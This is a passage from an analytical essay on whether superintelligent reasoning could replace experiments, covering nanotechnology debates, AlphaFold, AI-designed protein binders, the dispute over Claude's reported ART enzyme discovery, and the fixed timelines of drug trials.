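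The search also exploited gaps in the simulation. The program tested each design at 100 frequencies. With fewer, it tended to produce useless detectors that were sensitive only at the exact frequencies tested. Any powerful search has this tendency, because the highest-scoring design is often one whose performance the simulator overestimates. Drexler's engineer is safer, since a dull design with a wide margin doesn't depend on the simulator being exactly right. A superintelligence would search harder than this program did, so it would need to be more skeptical of its highest-scoring designs.

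The work appeared in *Physical Review X* in 2025. Nobody has yet built a full-scale detector from any of the designs, and doing so would take many years. Smaller computer-designed experiments have done well. In 2024, physicists at Nanjing University successfully ran a table-top experiment with entangled photons that another of Mario Krenn's programs had suggested.

Krenn and colleagues expect the approach to work wherever there is a huge number of possible designs, a clear measure of success, and a simulator that is reliable and reasonably fast. Detectors meet all three conditions. The fusion capsule met the first two, but its simulator wasn't reliable enough.

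### The dispute over molecular machines

Drexler developed exploratory engineering to argue that people could build gears, bearings and mechanical arms a few millionths of a millimetre across. He thinks the arms could make other things by pressing reactive molecules together at exactly the right spot. *Nanosystems* proposes making many of the parts from diamond-like materials because they are very stiff.

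Stiffness matters because heat makes the arm shake. The typical displacement of its tip is √(kT/s), where kT is 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature and s is the arm's stiffness. At 10 newtons per metre, the tip shakes by about 0.02 nanometres (nm), while neighbouring atoms in diamond are 0.15 nm apart. If a displacement of 0.1 nm is enough to put a molecule in the wrong place, the arm will misplace about one molecule in a million. Doubling the stiffness cuts the rate to less than one in 100 billion. Exploratory engineering works best on problems like this, where a modest margin nearly eliminates the errors.

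Yudkowsky goes further and claims that a superintelligence could design such machines mostly by calculation, starting with proteins that assemble themselves into a simple tool, which then builds stronger tools. This is close to the mail-order story that Kelly mocked. Drexler's argument requires only that the machines could exist, but Yudkowsky's also requires that the first ones could be made after very few experiments.

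The chemist Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a football-shaped carbon molecule, argued in 2001 that the machines could not exist. He said that a chemical reaction involves a dozen or so nearby atoms, and that an assembler would need to control them all. In his view, its "fingers" would be too fat to fit in the space, because they are made of atoms too, and too sticky, because an atom that bonded to a finger might not detach.

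Drexler replied that he had never proposed a finger for every atom. He said it was enough to hold two reactive molecules in the right position, much as cells do when they build proteins. Smalley answered that cells do this with enzymes, which need water and can't make materials such as steel. *Grey goo is unlikely* similarly argues that controlling a reaction takes a large, complex group of atoms to activate one molecule, bring in the other and guide them together, which amounts to an enzyme. Drexler's answer was that his machines would work in a vacuum and use mechanical force, so they would need neither water nor enzymes.

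Experiments have since ruled out the strict version of Smalley's argument, that a manipulator's fingers would be too fat or too sticky to place single atoms. In 2003 a Japanese team used the tip of a microscope probe to pull a single silicon atom out of a surface and put another back by mechanical contact alone. But they moved one atom at a time, on a very cold surface, which is still far from building a gear.

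Yudkowsky has a different reply to people who think biology marks the limit. A folded protein keeps its shape mostly through weak forces, while strong chemical bonds run all the way through diamond. Evolution had no easy way to build with diamond, so its absence from living cells is poor evidence that nobody else could build with it. This seems right, but it supports Drexler's claim more than Yudkowsky's, because whatever kept evolution from finding a way to build with diamond might also hinder a designer.

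titotal (2023), in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, looked at how far research on the diamond version had got and what had held it up. titotal works on simulations at this scale, though not on this topic specifically, and consulted Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, about the experiments. The essay is sceptical that an AI could invent the technology quickly. A critic of *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* complained that its evidence had little to do with the real disagreement. titotal replied that the technical obstacles and the state of the research are relevant to whether the thing is feasible. Both have a point. A small field that made slow progress on little money tells us hardly anything about a superintelligence, but the reasons for the slow progress may tell us a good deal.

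Experimenters usually can't see how the atoms at the tip of a probe are arranged, so they often push the tip into a surface repeatedly until it happens to work well. The arrangement depends on what has happened to that particular tip, and no calculation can supply it.

The other is the accuracy of the calculations. Suppose an arm is meant to cause one reaction, and an unwanted one needs 0.5 electronvolts more energy to start. At room temperature, the unwanted reaction then happens about four times in a billion, so a machine with a million parts would probably contain no mistakes. But common approximations can easily be wrong by 0.2 electronvolts. If the true difference is only 0.3 electronvolts, the same machine would contain about nine mistakes.

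Drexler would address this by using only reactions with a wider gap. If the calculated difference is a full electronvolt, an error of 0.2 hardly matters. A superintelligence could search a huge number of possible reactions for these, and I think it would probably find some. But the calculation covers only the unwanted reactions that somebody has thought to include, and Shockley's amplifier failed because of something he knew about and left out. In 2006 a committee of the American National Academies concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the error rates or speeds of such systems, and recommended experiments.

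Drexler has long suggested starting with softer materials. In 2006 Paul Rothemund designed flat shapes about 100 nm across, including a smiling face, and made them by mixing strands of DNA that folded as planned. He could do this largely by calculation because the rules for which DNA bases pair are simple and well known. But the shapes are floppy and can't press atoms together with nearly the precision Drexler's arms would need. Getting from DNA to diamond would take several generations of tools, each with new surfaces that nobody had measured.

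## How much experiment can be replaced in biology and medicine

Biologists can rarely design around what they don't know, because they have to work with cells and bodies as they are. Kelly concluded that no amount of thinking would reveal how a cell ages. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic and a former biologist, is much more hopeful. His October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* predicts that AI will bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years, though he expects this to take a great many experiments.

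### Amodei's estimate

The 5 to 10 years begin once "powerful AI" exists, which Amodei describes as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". More intelligence may add little to science if something else is scarce, and he names five limits: the speed of the outside world, missing data, the complexity of the thing under study, human constraints such as regulation, and the laws of physics. In biology, cells take days to grow and animal experiments take months. The data are plentiful but seldom isolate one effect from the thousands of others in a cell.

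He still expects a tenfold gain because he thinks a few discoveries matter far more than the rest. He estimates that about one major new tool or technique a year drives more than half of all progress in biology. The same few people often make these discoveries, sometimes with little money, which suggests to him that talent is scarcer than equipment. Many of the discoveries also don't depend on one another, so a large number of AI scientists could pursue them at once.

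Amodei doubts that a hundredfold gain is possible, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Suppose developing a treatment takes ten rounds of mouse experiments, each lasting three months and followed by three months of thinking. The project takes five years. If the thinking took no time, the project would still take two and a half years. A reasoner that also needed only three rounds would finish in nine months. Most of the gain therefore has to come from needing fewer rounds.

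He has not lowered his estimate since. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) expected powerful AI if progress continued for another year or two, which would put the end of his 5 to 10 years between 2032 and 2038. That September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that AI could cure most major diseases "in the next 5–10 years", or by 2031 to 2036. He also asked AI companies to slow down, but didn't say how much that would delay the cures.

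Some critics think progress will be much slower than such estimates suggest. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that AI models get good only at what they can practise, and that for most tasks the data they would need doesn't exist and can't be simulated. Learning more from each example doesn't help if there are no examples. He doubts that a datacentre of geniuses, largely cut off from the economy, would find a cure for Alzheimer's disease. This is a good argument against relying on theory alone but a weaker one against Amodei, whose AI would design and direct experiments. Reed also says that some data, such as what customers want, exists only once people use a product, but a laboratory can study cells without releasing a product.

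Others think Amodei is too cautious, because he seems to assume that AI will stay close to the level of the best human scientists for years. He expects it to keep improving, but with diminishing returns. In the mouse example, a much better mind could at most eliminate the three remaining rounds, and only if it could predict their results. Results are much easier to predict in some areas of biology than in others.

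### Protein structures

The most successful replacement for experiments so far is AlphaFold, a system from Google DeepMind that predicts the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds, and its shape largely determines what it does. Biologists used to find the shape mainly by crystallizing the protein and scattering X-rays off it, which could take years. In a blind test in 2020, AlphaFold predicted most shapes to within about the width of an atom. By 2022 DeepMind had released more than 200 million predicted structures, about a thousand times as many as experimenters had determined.

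AlphaFold's predictions count as theory alone, but they rest on existing data. DeepMind trained the system on about 170,000 structures from a public archive that biologists started in 1971. At roughly $100,000 each, those structures represent about $17 billion of laboratory work. Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* attributes AlphaFold's strength to specialised data that scientists collected over decades.

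It also compares the sequences of related proteins from many species. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a change in one often goes with a change in the other, so amino acids that vary together are probably close neighbours.

Methods that use physics alone have made much less progress, even though quantum mechanics should in principle determine how a protein folds. In 2011, researchers at D. E. Shaw Research used a computer they had built for the purpose to simulate the folding of 12 small proteins. Each had at most 80 amino acids, compared with about 400 in a typical human protein.

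In 2023 Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared AlphaFold's predicted protein structures with X-ray data. Even in the parts with AlphaFold's highest confidence scores, the errors were about twice as large as in good experimental structures, and about 10% of these parts were badly wrong. A biologist can often use a prediction in place of a first experiment, but someone designing a drug to fit a small pocket in the protein would usually want to check it by experiment.

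### Proteins designed on a computer

Protein designers work in the opposite direction, starting with a job and looking for a protein that will do it. They often want a "binder", a small protein that attaches to a target protein, because many medicines work by binding to a target and blocking it. The hit rate is the share of designs that bind when tested, so it determines how many tests each success takes.

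In 2022 David Baker's group at the University of Washington reported designing proteins that bind to 12 targets. The group had to test at least 15,000 designs for each target, and fewer than 1% worked. A year later, a new program, RFdiffusion, raised the group's hit rate to 19%.

Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes a campaign in which Claude models designed binders, proteins that attach to a target protein, with almost no human help. Claude chose where on each target the binder should attach. It then ran specialist programs to generate a shape, find a sequence of amino acids that would fold into it, and predict whether the two proteins would fit together. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested 1,320 designs. Of these, 354 bound, and 14 of the 15 targets had at least one design that worked.

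Antibodies are harder to design because they bind their targets with flexible loops. The American company Chai Discovery said earlier hit rates for antibodies designed from scratch were below 0.1%, and reported about 16% for its own system in 2025. Its competitor Nabla Bio reported 18% for full-length antibodies later that year.

| Designs | Hit rate | Designs tested per success |
|---|---|---|
| Small binders, Baker's group (2022) | Under 1% | More than 100 |
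| Small binders, RFdiffusion (2023) | 19% | 5 |
| Small binders, typical campaign (2026) | 10–15% | 7–10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, many targets at once (2026) | 22.6% | 4.4 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, many targets at once (2026) | 26.7% | 3.7 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, one target at a time (2026) | 35.1% | 2.8 |
| Antibodies, before 2025 | Under 0.1% | More than 1,000 |
| Antibodies, Chai Discovery (2025) | 16% | 6 |
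| Antibodies, Nabla Bio (2025) | 18% | 6 |

These rates aren't strictly comparable because the groups chose different targets and different standards for how tightly a protein must bind. The recent figures for Claude and for antibodies also come from the companies that built the systems. But these differences can't explain an improvement from thousands of tests per success to a handful.

A competition to design binders for the protein RBX1 offers a better comparison. Mythos Preview's hit rate was 40%, against 3.7% for the entrants, and its top-ranked design bound more tightly than the winner's. Most of the campaign's targets are standard, so Claude could have learned from published successes. Anthropic therefore included two newer targets, and Claude found binders for both.

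The average hit rate poorly predicts results for any one target. None of Claude's 90 designs for maltose-binding protein worked, which would be practically impossible if every design had a one in three chance. This protein is large, flexible and smooth, so a binder has little to hold on to. On TNFα, a target for drugs against inflammation, Opus 4.8 succeeded but the generally more capable Mythos Preview failed, and Anthropic doesn't know why.

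A higher hit rate saves less time than the table suggests. Claude had 24 or 48 hours for each design session, while the laboratory tests took weeks. A laboratory can test 30 or 300 designs in one batch, so needing fewer designs mostly saves money. A higher hit rate saves weeks only when the first batch contains a success and a second isn't needed. Binding is also only the first requirement for a drug, which must then reach the right tissue, last long enough in the body and do no serious harm.

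### Predicting what a cell will do

These later requirements depend on how whole cells respond, which is much harder to predict than a protein's shape. A person has about 20,000 genes, which form about 200 million pairs. Nobody will test every pair, so biologists have tried to train AI models to predict the effects of changing the activity of one or more genes.

In 2025 Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders compared seven such models with deliberately simple methods. They used data from human cells in which experimenters had increased the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes. The models trained on all the single genes and half the pairs, then predicted the results for the other half.

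The simplest serious alternative to the AI models added the two single effects together on a logarithmic scale. If boosting gene A doubles the activity of gene X, and boosting gene B triples it, this method predicts that boosting both will multiply it by six. None of the seven models did better. The additive method can't predict interactions, where changing two genes together does something that neither single effect suggests, but the AI models weren't good at predicting those either. When the researchers tested some models on changes to genes that had not been changed in the training data, none consistently beat a simple linear formula.

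Some newer results are more encouraging. The Arc Institute, a research organisation, trained a model called State on data from over 100 million treated cells and reported in 2025 that the model beat simple methods. State mainly predicts how a known treatment will affect a new type of cell, which is easier than predicting the effect of a new treatment. Later that year, Henry Miller and colleagues argued that the usual scores had understated how well AI models perform. Most genes barely respond to any given change, so a method that always predicts the average response can score well even though it ignores which change was made. Using scores that corrected for this, they found that several AI models beat the simple methods.

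These results don't show that a superintelligence would fail, because the models tested are small and specialised. The data may also be too noisy for any reasoner to do much better. One way to test this would be to repeat an experiment and measure how well the first run predicts the second. If the first run predicts the second far better than the additive method does, the data contain something that current models have missed.

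A cell can also contain parts that nobody fully understands. In 2016 Clyde Hutchison, Craig Venter and colleagues made a bacterium with only 473 genes, fewer than any other organism that could grow by itself in a laboratory. Their first design, based mostly on existing knowledge, didn't produce a living cell. They then disrupted genes one by one to see which the bacterium could do without. In the version that lived, 149 of the 473 genes had functions that were unknown or only vaguely known.

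Three years later, Magdalena Antczak and colleagues proposed functions for 66 of the 149 genes using only computer methods, such as comparing them with better-known relatives, which left 83. Another group studied a slightly larger version with 493 genes and counted about 90 whose functions were unclear. The number has probably fallen since, but nobody has explained them all.

Researchers made the larger version because the cells with 473 genes divided into odd shapes and sizes. In 2021 they found that putting back seven genes was enough to correct this, and only two of the seven had a known role in cell division. In 2022 a team at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of the larger version, using hundreds of measured reaction rates. The simulated cell makes the proteins of unknown function, but they have no effect in the simulation because the team didn't know what effect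 to give them.

A superintelligence could probably assign functions to more of these genes, since Antczak and colleagues did so for nearly half with the methods of 2019. But most of the genes they couldn't explain have no well-studied relatives, so the existing record contains the least information about them.

### A pattern in old DNA

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had found a previously unknown enzyme system in existing records. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues describe how their AI agents searched a database of 1.9 billion groups of proteins for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that about 950 agents worked for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for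 such enzymes and picked 20 for a closer look.

One of the 20 comes from large viruses that infect bacteria. Its gene sits next to a partner gene and a row of DNA repeats, each about 200 letters long. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a tool for editing genes. Yoon and colleagues call the new system ART.

According to Infobae's *Una IA encontró algo nuevo dentro de un virus* (2026), the biologists who published the genome of one of these viruses in 2021 identified the enzyme but didn't mention the repeats or the partner gene. Claude noticed the repeats by reading the raw DNA, without a program designed to find them. The researchers then showed the same sequences to seven Claude models. The four most capable models spotted the repeats at least 90% of the time when the DNA was pasted into the question. One model's rate dropped to 32%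 when it was given the DNA in files and a set of analysis tools. It often missed the repeats because it never read a stretch long enough to contain two of them.

A few days after the announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said that his group had been studying the same enzymes for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that he said the group had been sharing its research with Claude and that Anthropic's finding matched the group's work. The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал* adds that he first found the enzymes in 2022, and that his group identified the RNA molecules associated with them more than a year before the announcement, by analysing the same data from a 2022 experiment that Anthropic says Claude found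 by itself. Mestre had used Anthropic's models constantly for the previous three years and had uploaded drafts of his dissertation to Claude. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that Claude had not been trained on users' conversations and that Anthropic's biologists couldn't see those conversations.

Mestre told CNN, in a report carried by Scripps News, that the research he had shared was unpublished, but that he wasn't accusing Anthropic of deliberately taking it and couldn't prove that it had. He thinks it more likely that Anthropic's scientists gave Claude more guidance than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin points out that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists. The test with seven models shows that Claude could have spotted the repeats without any leak once it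 was looking at the right stretch of DNA, but not how much help it had in finding that stretch.

The dispute affects how much credit Claude deserves, but both accounts support the view that a careful reader can find new biological systems in public data. Neither group knows what ART does. Yoon and colleagues report that the repeats are very active while the virus infects a bacterium, which suggests that they matter to the infection. Finding out how will probably require removing them from the virus and seeing what changes. Hindustan Times notes that human scientists carry out all the laboratory's experiments and that Amodei called the finding "preliminary".

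CRISPR's history gives an idea of how much can be discovered from existing data. Japanese biologists noticed its repeats in 1987. In 2003 the Spanish microbiologist Francisco Mojica compared about 4,500 of the stretches between such repeats with published DNA and found 88 that matched known sequences, mostly from viruses and other invaders. He conjectured that CRISPR was an immune system. He was right, but the confirmation came from an experiment in 2007, when researchers at the food company Danisco showed that adding or removing these stretches changed which viruses the bacteria could resist.

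Amodei cites CRISPR as a discovery that people could have made much earlier, since it took about 25 years to get from the first repeats to gene editing, but this is only partly true. Even in 2003, only 2% of the stretches of DNA between the repeats matched any known sequence, because biologists had sequenced so few viruses. They had sequenced far fewer in 1987, when the repeats were first reported, so a superintelligence would probably have found no matches then. It might have saved a few years after 2003, when most of the delay came because Mojica struggled to publish his paper and nobody had yet tested his idea by experiment.

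### From a design to a medicine

Design can be a small part of developing a medicine, as Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine shows. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January 2020, and American government scientists and Moderna finalized the vaccine's sequence two days later.

| Dates in 2020 | Days | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 January | 2 | Designing the vaccine |
| 13 January – 16 March | 63 | Making the first doses and checking them |
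| 16 March – 27 July | 133 | Small trials, and preparing the large one |
| 27 July – 30 November | 126 | Trial with about 30,000 volunteers |
| 30 November – 18 December | 18 | Review by the American regulator |

Designing the vaccine took two of the 342 days, and it was that quick only because of earlier experiments. The vaccine makes the body produce the virus's spike protein, which tends to change shape. Researchers studying a related virus had found that altering two amino acids holds the spike in the right shape, and published this in 2017.

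A superintelligence could have shortened the preparations between the trials, but much of the large trial's length was fixed. Volunteers received two doses 28 days apart, and the researchers counted infections only from 14 days after the second dose, so nobody contributed to the main result for the first six weeks. The regulator also wanted at least half the volunteers to have two months of follow-up after their second dose. The gap between doses and the follow-up alone require about three months. Amodei thinks regulators should arguably have approved vaccines like this one in about two months, which would have meant accepting less follow-up.

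His better point is that drugs that work very well need smaller trials. Suppose half of all patients recover without treatment. To reliably detect a drug that raises this to 55%, researchers need about 1,560 patients per group. If the drug raises it to 80%, they need about 36 per group. Many trials are long and expensive because the drugs barely work, so a superintelligence that found better drugs would also speed up testing, though each trial would still have to run long enough to see whether patients recover.

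Most drugs that enter trials fail. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an American trade group, analysed trials from 2011 to 2020:

| Stage | Average length (years) | Share that pass | What sets the shortest possible time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1: safety in a few people | 2.3 | 52% | Raising the dose step by step and watching for harm |
| Phase 2: first signs of benefit | 3.6 | 29% | Time for the drug to work |
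| Phase 3: benefit in a large group | 3.3 | 58% | Time for the disease to progress without the drug |
| Regulator's decision | 1.3 | 91% | Time to check the evidence |

Only about one in 13 of the drugs got through all four stages. Phase 2 has the lowest pass rate because it is often the first test of whether an idea that worked in mice also works in people. If better reasoning raised that rate from 29% to 80%, about one drug in five would reach patients. But each successful drug would still take more than ten years unless the trials also got shorter. Some of that time goes on planning, finding patients and paperwork, which AI could reduce. The rest depends on how fast the drug works and the disease progresses.

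A 2024 review by Madura Jayatunga and colleagues found that 21 of 24 AI-designed drugs had passed phase 1, which is well above average, but only 4 of 10 had passed phase 2. Ten ordinary drugs would do at least that well in phase 2 about a third of the time by luck, so this early evidence doesn't show that AI has improved phase 2 success, the most important step.

Rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine, is one of the most advanced of these drugs. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. Insilico used AI to choose both the protein to block and the molecule to block it with, and had a candidate in about 18 months instead of the more usual three to four years. In a phase 2a trial published in 2025, 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. By the end, those on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more air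 than at the start, and those on the placebo 20 millilitres less.

That result is promising, but only 18 patients took the highest dose, and the trial's main purpose was to test safety. The true gain at that dose could be anywhere from about 11 to 186 millilitres. Phase 3 trials usually follow patients with this disease for a year because the damage builds up slowly. AI shortened the search for the drug by perhaps two years, but it can't shorten the follow-up.

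Follow-up is an even bigger problem for drugs against ageing, because a mouse lives two or three years and a person about eighty. Researchers could save decades by measuring something that changes early and predicts later health, such as the level of a protein in the blood. But they would have to know that changing that level also changes later health.

Patients with extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die, so in the 1980s doctors gave them drugs that suppressed the extra beats. A trial then found that two of these drugs more than doubled the death rate, even though they suppressed the extra beats. Over about ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo.

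A superintelligence could look for better early signs of ageing in existing health records, some of which follow hundreds of thousands of people for many years. Such records would have misled it about the heart drugs that suppressed extra heartbeats, because extra heartbeats did predict death. Old drug trials would be more useful, since they record both the early measurements and what later happened to people who took the drug. But very few lasted long enough to show an effect on ageing.
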